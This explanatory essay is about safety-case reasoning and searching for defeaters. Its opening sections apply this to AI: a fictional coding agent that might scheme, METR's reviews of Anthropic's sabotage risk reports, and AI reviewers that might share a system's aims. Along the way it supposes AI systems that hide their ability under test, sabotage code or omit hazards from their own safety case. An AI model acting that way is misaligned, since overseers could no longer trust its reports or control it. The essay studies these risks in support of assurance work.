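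The replacement claim is that RobotCorp's checks will catch at least a stated share of the harmful code changes made by an adversary of stated ability, without too many false alarms. RobotCorp can test this by planting harmful changes and counting how many the checks catch. Unlike the old claim, the new one doesn't assume that a human reviewer can outsmart the agent, and the team cancelled four doubts about that assumption.

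The new claim is an improvement, but it is also checkable, so it needs the same scrutiny. RobotCorp's engineers could plant 200 harmful changes, catch 198, and accurately report a 99% catch rate. That would still be weak evidence if a scheming agent's changes were unlike the ones the engineers thought of. The team hasn't yet set the required catch rate or gathered the evidence.

### Seventeen open doubts

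Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters for the RobotCorp case. Four concern control of the agent, 11 concern the inherited claim that it lacks the ability to scheme, and three concern the structure of the argument. Only the doubt about the withdrawn substitution has gone. The other 17 remain unresolved, and the team rated six of them high in severity:

| Open doubt | Why passing the existing tests doesn't settle it |
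|---|---|
| The AI may act faster than people can respond | The tests measure stealth, and a fast enough system may not need it |
| The safeguards may share a weakness | Each could pass its own test and all could fail together |
| The evidence on stealth and on situational awareness comes from the same kind of test | One flaw in the method could affect both results |
| Tools, memory and accumulated context may add abilities | The tests covered a model without them |
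| The model may recognise a test and change its behaviour | A low score could mean inability or concealment |
| Long use of the agent may change how employees behave | No test of the agent measures this |

All six defeaters can be right even if every reported test result is true. The team thinks more evidence can't resolve the last one, because nobody can foresee how employees will change.

The team rates the doubt about the agent recognising tests as high only for the inability argument. It thinks this doubt doesn't apply to control, because RobotCorp's checks examine the code the agent writes and don't depend on its test scores. This reasoning is only partly convincing, because someone has to decide how clever the planted changes should be, and if tests underrate the agent, those changes may be easier to catch than the agent's own.

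The team found some of its doubts by listing the case's simplifications and asking whether each was "true enough" for the decision. It tested four, and none passed. It also compared the case with guidance on human insiders from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. The comparison exposed routes to harm that the case had left out, such as an agent manipulating employees or helping an outsider gain access.

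Because of these findings, the team changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying to develop controls and collect evidence. This is a sensible way to handle unresolved doubts, since RobotCorp could resume the work after stopping it but couldn't undo a death. However, RobotCorp is fictional, and a real company with competitors already using such agents might find it harder to wait.

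### What outside reviewers objected to

Outsiders have also reviewed real safety cases. DeepMind published its scheming case, and the team that reviewed it had little contact with the company. Anthropic gave reviewers much more access. Its risk reports contain the same kind of argument as a safety case, and *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* came out with an internal review and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

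METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the later Claude Opus 4.6. In both, METR agreed that the risk of the models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low. It also rated each of Anthropic's main claims separately for "analytical rigor", meaning whether the reasoning supports the claim, and "adequacy of information", meaning whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly and fully. Counting the ratings gives this result:

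| Review | Claims rated | Significant problems with reasoning | Significant problems with information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| March 2026 | 15 | 7 | 0 |

By 2026, then, METR's significant objections were all about what followed from the evidence. Reasoning is a wider category than relevance, but several objections were relevance defeaters in all but name:

- Anthropic cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 with malicious prompts as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was "barely any evidence", because a model can be both easy to trick and highly capable.
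- Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on Opus 4.6's ability to work autonomously was a small survey of its own staff. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities.
- Opus 4.6 behaved well in artificial scenarios designed to tempt it. METR expected that models could recognise such scenarios as artificial, which would weaken the results as evidence about real use.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) contains an even clearer case. It objects that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. A claim that a model can't fully replace researchers could therefore be true while the danger was already growing.

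The zero in the table doesn't mean all the evidence was correct. A reviewer can find evidence clearly explained without being able to check it, and much of METR's information came from Anthropic. In private correspondence, for example, Anthropic told METR that one experiment, on whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere.

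METR's own reasoning needs the same check. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is relevant to harms that appear quickly and in public. Like the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, it is much weaker evidence about hazards that can stay hidden. Two other routes in Anthropic's report, hidden flaws in code and poisoned training data for future models, might have no visible effect for months.

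The reviews led to changes. A draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, but the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February version of the Opus 4.6 report and a revision it received on 3 March.

METR also asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. Any reviewer can ask this. If the developer can't name such a result, its evidence may have little bearing on the claim.

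### When the system is more capable than its reviewer

An AI system more capable than its reviewers may find a route to harm that none of them can imagine. Comparing independent searches wouldn't reveal this, because reviewers who all overlook the same doubt will produce matching lists. Barrett and colleagues discuss the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI would understand people better than people understood it. They also cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They conclude that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems.

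Outside experts help when the doubt that developers missed is familiar in another field. Specialists in human insiders could have told RobotCorp about manipulated employees, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case found counter-examples in ordinary software failures. But experts may be no better than the developers at spotting a route to harm that has no precedent. They also need time, and the review of DeepMind's case took three months, long enough for a developer to release another model.

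However, a reviewer doesn't always need to find a route to harm to reject the claim that none exists. They can show that the search was too narrow, for example because the tests left out tools the model will have, without knowing what the model would do with those tools. This works when the gap is visible in the argument, but not when every step looks sound and finding the mistake would take an idea nobody has had yet.

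AI assistance could close some of that gap. Models can already suggest defeaters that people have missed, and checking a suggested doubt is often easier than thinking of it. The main danger is that the assistant will leave some defeaters out. If it is weaker than the system under review, it has the same problem as a human reviewer. If it is a copy or close relative, it may share that system's blind spots or, in the worst case, its aims. This difficulty has already come up in practice. METR quotes Anthropic's statement that some tests of Opus 4.6 relied largely on grading by the older Opus 4.5. The RobotCorp team lists selective omission of hazards as a danger if an agent helps to write its own safety case, and proposes that nothing the agent writes should count as evidence until someone has independently established it.

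Reviewers could use models from several developers and plant flaws in a safety case to see which models find them. This would expose a poor or dishonest model, but only for the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant.

The remaining reply is to treat anything nobody can explain as an open doubt, even if nobody can say how it would lead to harm. Barrett and colleagues describe a procedure for this, in which the decision-maker keeps a register of what they don't understand and records whether the decision depends on each entry. If it does, they must resolve the gap, give good reasons for relying on someone else's understanding, or decline to decide. Even vague unease is a reason to investigate, and it becomes a defeater if the investigation doesn't resolve it. Barrett and colleagues also designed tests of understanding, such as predicting how a change would affect the argument or finding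 a planted error, but nobody has taken them yet.

This rule would block every frontier model if applied strictly, because nobody can fully explain how one works. A looser version relies on the reviewer to judge which gaps matter, and a reviewer without enough expertise may judge wrongly. It is still the strongest of the three replies, because the reviewer no longer has to imagine the attack. Instead, the developers have to show why the gap doesn't matter, or restrict what the system can do until they can.

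Such restrictions are most convincing when they hold whatever the AI does. One part of the RobotCorp argument relies on physical limits built into the robot, which software can't override. If a robot arm can't push hard enough to injure anyone, a reviewer doesn't need to predict how a scheming agent might write its code, but must confirm that the agent can't alter the limit and that the limit is low enough to protect a person caught between the arm and a wall. The limit also doesn't prevent harm by other routes, such as the company's finance systems, where RobotCorp has so far written down claims but gathered no evidence.

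## What use in industry has shown

There are few accounts of people using defeaters on real products rather than invented ones like the drone, partly because companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. Most come from people who did the work or who sell tools for it. They include a few genuine relevance defeaters and some useful figures on cost.

### More than twenty problems after six successful audits

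BlackBerry QNX prepared safety cases for its operating system in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2016. Each time, its engineers wrote the argument twice. One version was a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which the auditors expected. The other was a Bayesian belief network, a diagram with probabilities attached to its parts, meant to convince QNX's own safety engineers. All six cases satisfied the auditors. From 2013, the cases covered the strictest level of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars.

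For the 2018 certification, the engineers switched to eliminative argumentation. Hobbs reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019) that they found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed, some procedural and some technical. They fixed the trivial ones immediately. Others would take longer to fix and led to 13 concession requests to TÜV Rheinland, the certification body. In a concession request, a company admits that it doesn't fully follow some paragraph of the standard, sets out a plan to correct this and promises regular updates.

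Hobbs describes three of the problems. He doesn't sort them by kind, but the definitions of the three kinds of defeater fit them fairly well:

| What people believed | What the engineers found | Kind of defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers publish static analysis results whenever they put code up for review | Some didn't publish new results after changing the code and resubmitting it | Rebutting |
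| Customers regularly receive a list of bugs that could affect safety | QNX didn't always keep to the schedule | Rebutting |
| Fault injection tests show how the system copes with random errors | The injected errors didn't truly represent the errors that occur in the field | Undercutting (relevance) |

The static analysis problem could also count as undermining. If the claim is that the shipped code has no unexplained warnings, the published results are invalid evidence because they describe an earlier version.

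Fault injection means deliberately causing errors, in this case in the kernel (the core of the operating system), to see how the software responds. QNX's engineers raised several doubts about these tests, including that they ran them too rarely and didn't aim them at the most important data. They could not completely eliminate one doubt, that the injected errors might not resemble real ones. An auditor who repeated every test and got the same results would still not have known whether they did.

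This doubt was also the hardest of the three to settle. QNX responded to the late bug lists by adding a measure of timely delivery to its quarterly quality review, which will show whether the lists are late again. It also took steps to make the errors in its fault injection tests more realistic. That reduces the doubt, but somebody still has to judge whether the errors are realistic enough.

Hobbs also gives a hypothetical relevance defeater about programmers' competence. The claim is that the programmers have all completed training courses, and the evidence is their training records. The records may be accurate even if the course took place two years ago, focused on the wrong programming language and had a teacher who was presenting the material for the first time.

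Hobbs worked at QNX. Nobody prepared a second 2018 case in the old way for comparison, and the engineers already had experience with the product from six earlier rounds. Hobbs doesn't report how many problems preparing each earlier case had uncovered, so it's hard to tell whether twenty is a lot. He acknowledges that audits could have found all three of his examples without the new method.

The account is difficult to dismiss because these were professionally prepared cases for a product that QNX knew well. Some of the credit probably belongs to the questions rather than the notation. The programmers who described the static analysis problem had worried about it for some time but thought it too minor to report, so a hostile interview might have revealed it without any diagram. The fault injection problem is better evidence for the method itself, because the engineers found it by deliberately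 attacking the link between a test and its conclusion.

### A safety case for a particle accelerator

The most detailed published study concerns the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which sends two beams of particles around a 27-kilometre ring. Each beam carries as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots and can wreck parts of the machine if it strays. About 4,000 monitors detect escaping particles, and the protection system is meant to divert the beams into a large block of graphite within 400 microseconds of a failure.

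*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes how three engineers and a PhD student built an eliminative argument for this system from public documents. The engineers worked for Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian firm that assesses safety risks. The argument has 506 nodes, 105 of them defeaters, and took 91.9 workdays, including a review by other engineers at the firm.

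Viger and colleagues call this effort negligible compared with the ten years it took to build the accelerator and the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system. Almost any review would look small by that standard. They left out a comparison with other reliability analysis methods, which would have been more useful to someone choosing a method. A more practical figure is slightly less than one workday per defeater, including the time the team spent learning how the system works.

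The team sorted its defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument and the list:

| How the public documents deal with the doubt | Team's count | Count after CERN's review |
|---|---|---|
| They explain it and its solution precisely | 13 | 23 |
| They explain it, but the solution is not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
| They address the risk without spelling it out | 24 | 14 |
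| They don't explore it | 6 | 3 |
| Nothing in them removes the risk | 9 | 7 |
| The doubt is not a significant risk | 3 | 1 |

After the review, ten defeaters remained that the public documents didn't explore or resolve, and CERN's experts confirmed that all ten mattered. The published accounts differ on how serious this was. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, states that the ten exposed unmitigated risks in the protection system. But *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument* (Joyce, Millet and colleagues, 2023), which many of the same people worked on, states that the method revealed no previously unknown vulnerabilities, only gaps in the public documentation. The 2025 study also describes the ten as missing from the documents. The safer reading is that an outside team found ten things CERN hadn't fully written up, and that CERN's engineers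 already knew about the underlying risks.

Even if it doesn't uncover a danger, such a case could be valuable. Viger and colleagues point out that it preserves knowledge an organisation might otherwise lose when its experts retire.

### What a recall of 0.94 leaves out

Viger and colleagues scored the team's search with two standard measures. Precision is the share of the doubts it reported that were real. The team had classed 102 defeaters as relevant, and CERN's experts agreed with every one, which gives a precision of 1. Recall is the share of all real doubts that the team found. Here they counted six misses:

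- CERN's experts added one new defeater.
- They changed three of the team's claims into defeaters.
- They judged that two doubts the team had dismissed as irrelevant did matter.

Recall is therefore 102 / (102 + 6), or 0.94.

Nobody knows how many real doubts exist. The calculation counts a doubt as missed only if CERN's reviewers noticed it while reading somebody else's finished argument, so it leaves out any doubt that occurred to neither group. If there were 50 of those, the true recall would be 102 / 158, or about 0.65, but the reported figure would still be 0.94. If the CERN experts had listed their own doubts before seeing the argument, the overlap between the two groups' doubts would have given a better estimate.

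The perfect precision is also less impressive than it looks, because the team worked from documents in which CERN explained how it had dealt with various dangers. Those documents already addressed 94 of the 104 doubts that CERN considered relevant. Viger and colleagues expect lower precision and recall for less mature systems. The three CERN reviewers also co-wrote the study.

The team dismissed three defeaters as unimportant and was wrong about two of them, which deserves more attention than either score. Three is a tiny number, but the team was experienced, so these mistakes are a good reason to make developers write down why they dismissed a doubt.

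### Beams that are denser than normal

One of the defeaters shows how a claim can be true only under normal conditions. The team claimed that parts of the beam dumping system would safely absorb any beam losses. Its evidence was that these absorbers can withstand the heat from a beam with the usual density of particles. Someone objected that the beam might be abnormal. The dumping system doesn't control the beam's density, so even if its engineers established the absorbers' heat capacity beyond doubt, they couldn't promise that the absorbers would survive.

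This is a relevance defeater, and testing the absorbers more thoroughly at normal density would not have removed it. The answer was in another branch of the argument, which explains how the monitors check that the beam stays at normal density. A different team member had written that branch.

The team found six links of this kind between branches, all beneath defeaters. Joyce and colleagues report that the links between subsystems particularly interested CERN's experts. The team had looked for links mainly by taking each defeater and asking whether another subsystem dealt with it, so it was bound to find most of them there. The study shows that this procedure works, but it does not rule out that other methods would have found the same links.

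It also can't show how common relevance defeaters are, because Viger and colleagues didn't sort the 105 defeaters by kind, which they suggest as future work. Anyone could do the counting, since the whole argument is public. Rees notes in *A Discussion and Evaluation of the use of Eliminative Argumentation* that methods of risk assessment are difficult to compare because so few large cases are public, and he proposes this one as a shared test case.

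### Seven more systems from the same firm

In 2020, Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of Critical Systems Labs described their use of eliminative argumentation on seven industrial systems. Viger and colleagues summarise that work. Four of the cases were for vehicles and had between 149 and 513 nodes. Two rail cases had 40 and 95 nodes, and one industrial control case had 14. Diemert and Joyce reported that the method increased confidence in the cases and helped with independent safety assessment.

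They presented these lessons informally and didn't publish the complete cases, so readers can't check which doubts they found or what happened to those doubts. The work does show that the method can handle real products, whereas the 2015 report that named the method used three artificial examples of about 30 nodes each.

Much of this record comes from a small group of people. Diemert and Joyce both worked on the CERN case, and their firm makes Socrates, the software the team used to build it. They also wrote *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* with Goodenough and Weinstock, two of the method's inventors. QNX discussed its results with the same two inventors afterwards. The findings may still be right, but four favourable reports from people who work together are weaker evidence than four independent ones.

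### What 19 practitioners said

For a 2024 study, Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on assurance cases about how they gain confidence in those cases. Twelve had used defeaters. Five had questioned an argument step by step, three had used confidence arguments, and at most two had used Assurance 2.0.

The researchers deliberately defined methods broadly and grouped several practices under the word "defeaters", so 12 out of 19 is weaker evidence of wide adoption than it seems. Gohar and colleagues found that some organisations carry out a single round of defeater analysis, while others return several times to the riskiest areas. Some use it to identify risks in general and others to attack the system as an adversary would. The interviews can't show how many of the 12 were looking for claims that are true but irrelevant, and a sample of 19 is too small to estimate how common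 any of these methods is across industry. Diemert's 2026 dissertation still describes knowledge of what practitioners have adopted as limited.

People who had used defeaters generally found them valuable. One of them, P02 in the study, described their effect on an organisation that had already produced safety cases for several releases of its product. This account closely resembles QNX's and may well come from the same company, so it shouldn't count as a second success.

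Users also complained that the search for defeaters has no natural end, whereas established techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis come with guidance on when the work is complete. Millet and colleagues partly addressed this in the CERN case by tracking how quickly new defeaters appeared. They used this rate to judge when the team understood the system well enough to put searching questions to CERN's experts. The rate is worth tracking, although it could also fall because the team is tired or has run out of ideas. Practitioners were also unsure whether to leave a defeater in the argument after resolving it. Some thought that a visible record of real problems and their solutions increased confidence.

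The reasons the other seven did not use defeaters are less clear. The barriers that practitioners named, chiefly extra work, applied to assessing confidence by any method. The evidence on effort is mixed. At CERN, the case took about three months of a small team's time. QNX reported a significant saving because the new argument satisfied both the auditors and its own engineers, so it could stop preparing a second version. A company that already writes only one argument would save nothing this way.

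### Nobody seems to have planted the flaws

A controlled experiment could test whether these methods work. Researchers would plant flaws in a safety case and randomly assign reviewers to three groups. One group would review the case in its usual way, one would receive a list of fallacies, and one would search for defeaters. The researchers would then compare how many planted flaws each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took. If they recorded which flaws concerned relevance, they could also learn whether a method helps reviewers find those.

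No experiment of this kind appears to have been published. Viger and colleagues cite a complaint by Ibrahim Habli and others that the field has not systematically evaluated when, how and why its methods help. The nearest experiment they describe involved 31 master's students but tested rules for calculating confidence instead. The trials planned for the fallacy list seem to have produced no results.

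Such an experiment could be small. Suppose unaided reviewers find 30% of the planted relevance flaws, reviewers with a defeater method find 50%, and individual scores typically vary by 20 percentage points around each average. With about 17 reviewers in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding qualified reviewers and writing flaws subtle enough to resemble real ones would be harder than the statistics.

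Software engineers have run similar experiments on inspecting code and other documents. A main finding is that teams find more defects when they read with a particular scenario in mind than when they follow a general checklist. This somewhat supports starting from a specific harm instead of a list of fallacies. But the finding may not carry over, because competent reviewers can disagree about whether a true claim is relevant, whereas a coding error is either there or not.

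### Assurance 2.0 in the ARCOS programme

Assurance 2.0 has been tried mostly by its developers. They did much of that work under ARCOS (Automated Rapid Certification of Software), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their report on defeaters with ARCOS funding, as members of the team that developed the Clarissa software.

*Assurance 2.0 and Clarisssa tool chain* (Bloomfield, 2024) describes a trial on HARDENS, a demonstration of a digital system for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The Clarissa team tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind a design that others had produced and that was incomplete in parts. For some of the evidence, the team found only instructions for generating it, and assumed they would work.

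The team identified four classes of defeater, which Bloomfield gives only as headings. Two look like relevance defeaters. The first concerns places where developers rewrote a model as code without formally proving that the two match, so a proof about the model may not apply to the code. The second concerns parts that people wrote by hand, including the user interface and the self-test. The remaining two classes concern requirements for keeping components independent and tracing the formal requirements back to the original request.

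The trial shows that the method can produce specific doubts about a realistic design. It can't show how many doubts the method missed, because the team had no list of known flaws to compare them with. Bloomfield adds that some of the doubts may come from the team's misunderstandings and others from the limited scope of the study. The trial was meant to illustrate the method and to help the US nuclear regulator. The team didn't try to judge whether HARDENS would be acceptable in a real reactor, and they left out confirmation measures and the calculation of confidence.

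Assurance 2.0's fixed kinds of argument step have a somewhat firmer basis. Bloomfield reports that they came from studying 11 earlier pieces of work, on subjects including medical devices, weapons, payment systems and an electronic voting machine, and that a small set of steps was enough to express the arguments people actually made. This doesn't show whether writing a case in this form helps anyone notice a bad step.

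No independent evaluation of Assurance 2.0 from ARCOS appears to be public. The closest to a test on someone else's finished safety case is the review of DeepMind's scheming argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that two team members each took one branch, examined the logic of every element in it and then criticised each other's work. Besides defeaters, the review found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and steps with no stated justification. This adversarial reading was useful, but Bloomfield was also on that team, and nobody gave the same case to a second team using another method.

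### How far the record supports looking for relevance defeaters

Two well-documented relevance defeaters from real products are a small sample. The errors that QNX injected didn't represent real ones, and CERN's absorbers depended on a beam density that their own subsystem didn't control. Both cases show that people can find this kind of doubt in a mature product with competent engineers, and at QNX six audits had missed it. The cases don't show how often it occurs. Hobbs chose three examples from more than twenty problems, so although one of the three concerned relevance, we can't conclude that a third of what QNX found did.

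In both examples, the evidence was sound within its limits, but someone else had the knowledge that was missing. QNX needed to know which errors occur in its customers' equipment, and the engineer writing about CERN's absorbers needed a colleague who understood the monitors. A reviewer who questions only the people responsible for a test is therefore likely to miss such doubts. This pattern comes from just two examples, but acting on it takes only a few extra conversations.

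Published reports contain almost nothing about failures. No company has published an account of searching for defeaters, finding none that mattered and then having an accident, and companies have little reason to publish one. None of these studies compares accident rates, so the claim that the method makes products safer still rests mainly on the opinion of people who like it. Gohar and colleagues add that most published work concerns defeaters that developers raise while writing a safety case, and that little of it covers using defeaters to audit a finished case.

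At the CERN team's rate, investigating a dozen doubts about the worst hazard would take one person about two weeks, so a company needn't wait for better studies. It could also produce some of the missing evidence as it went. It would complete its ordinary review first, then have people who hadn't seen the results search for defeaters. For each defeater, it would record the kind, who found it, whether the ordinary review had caught it, and whether it turned out to be right. One more column in QNX's list of more than twenty problems would have shown how many were about relevance.
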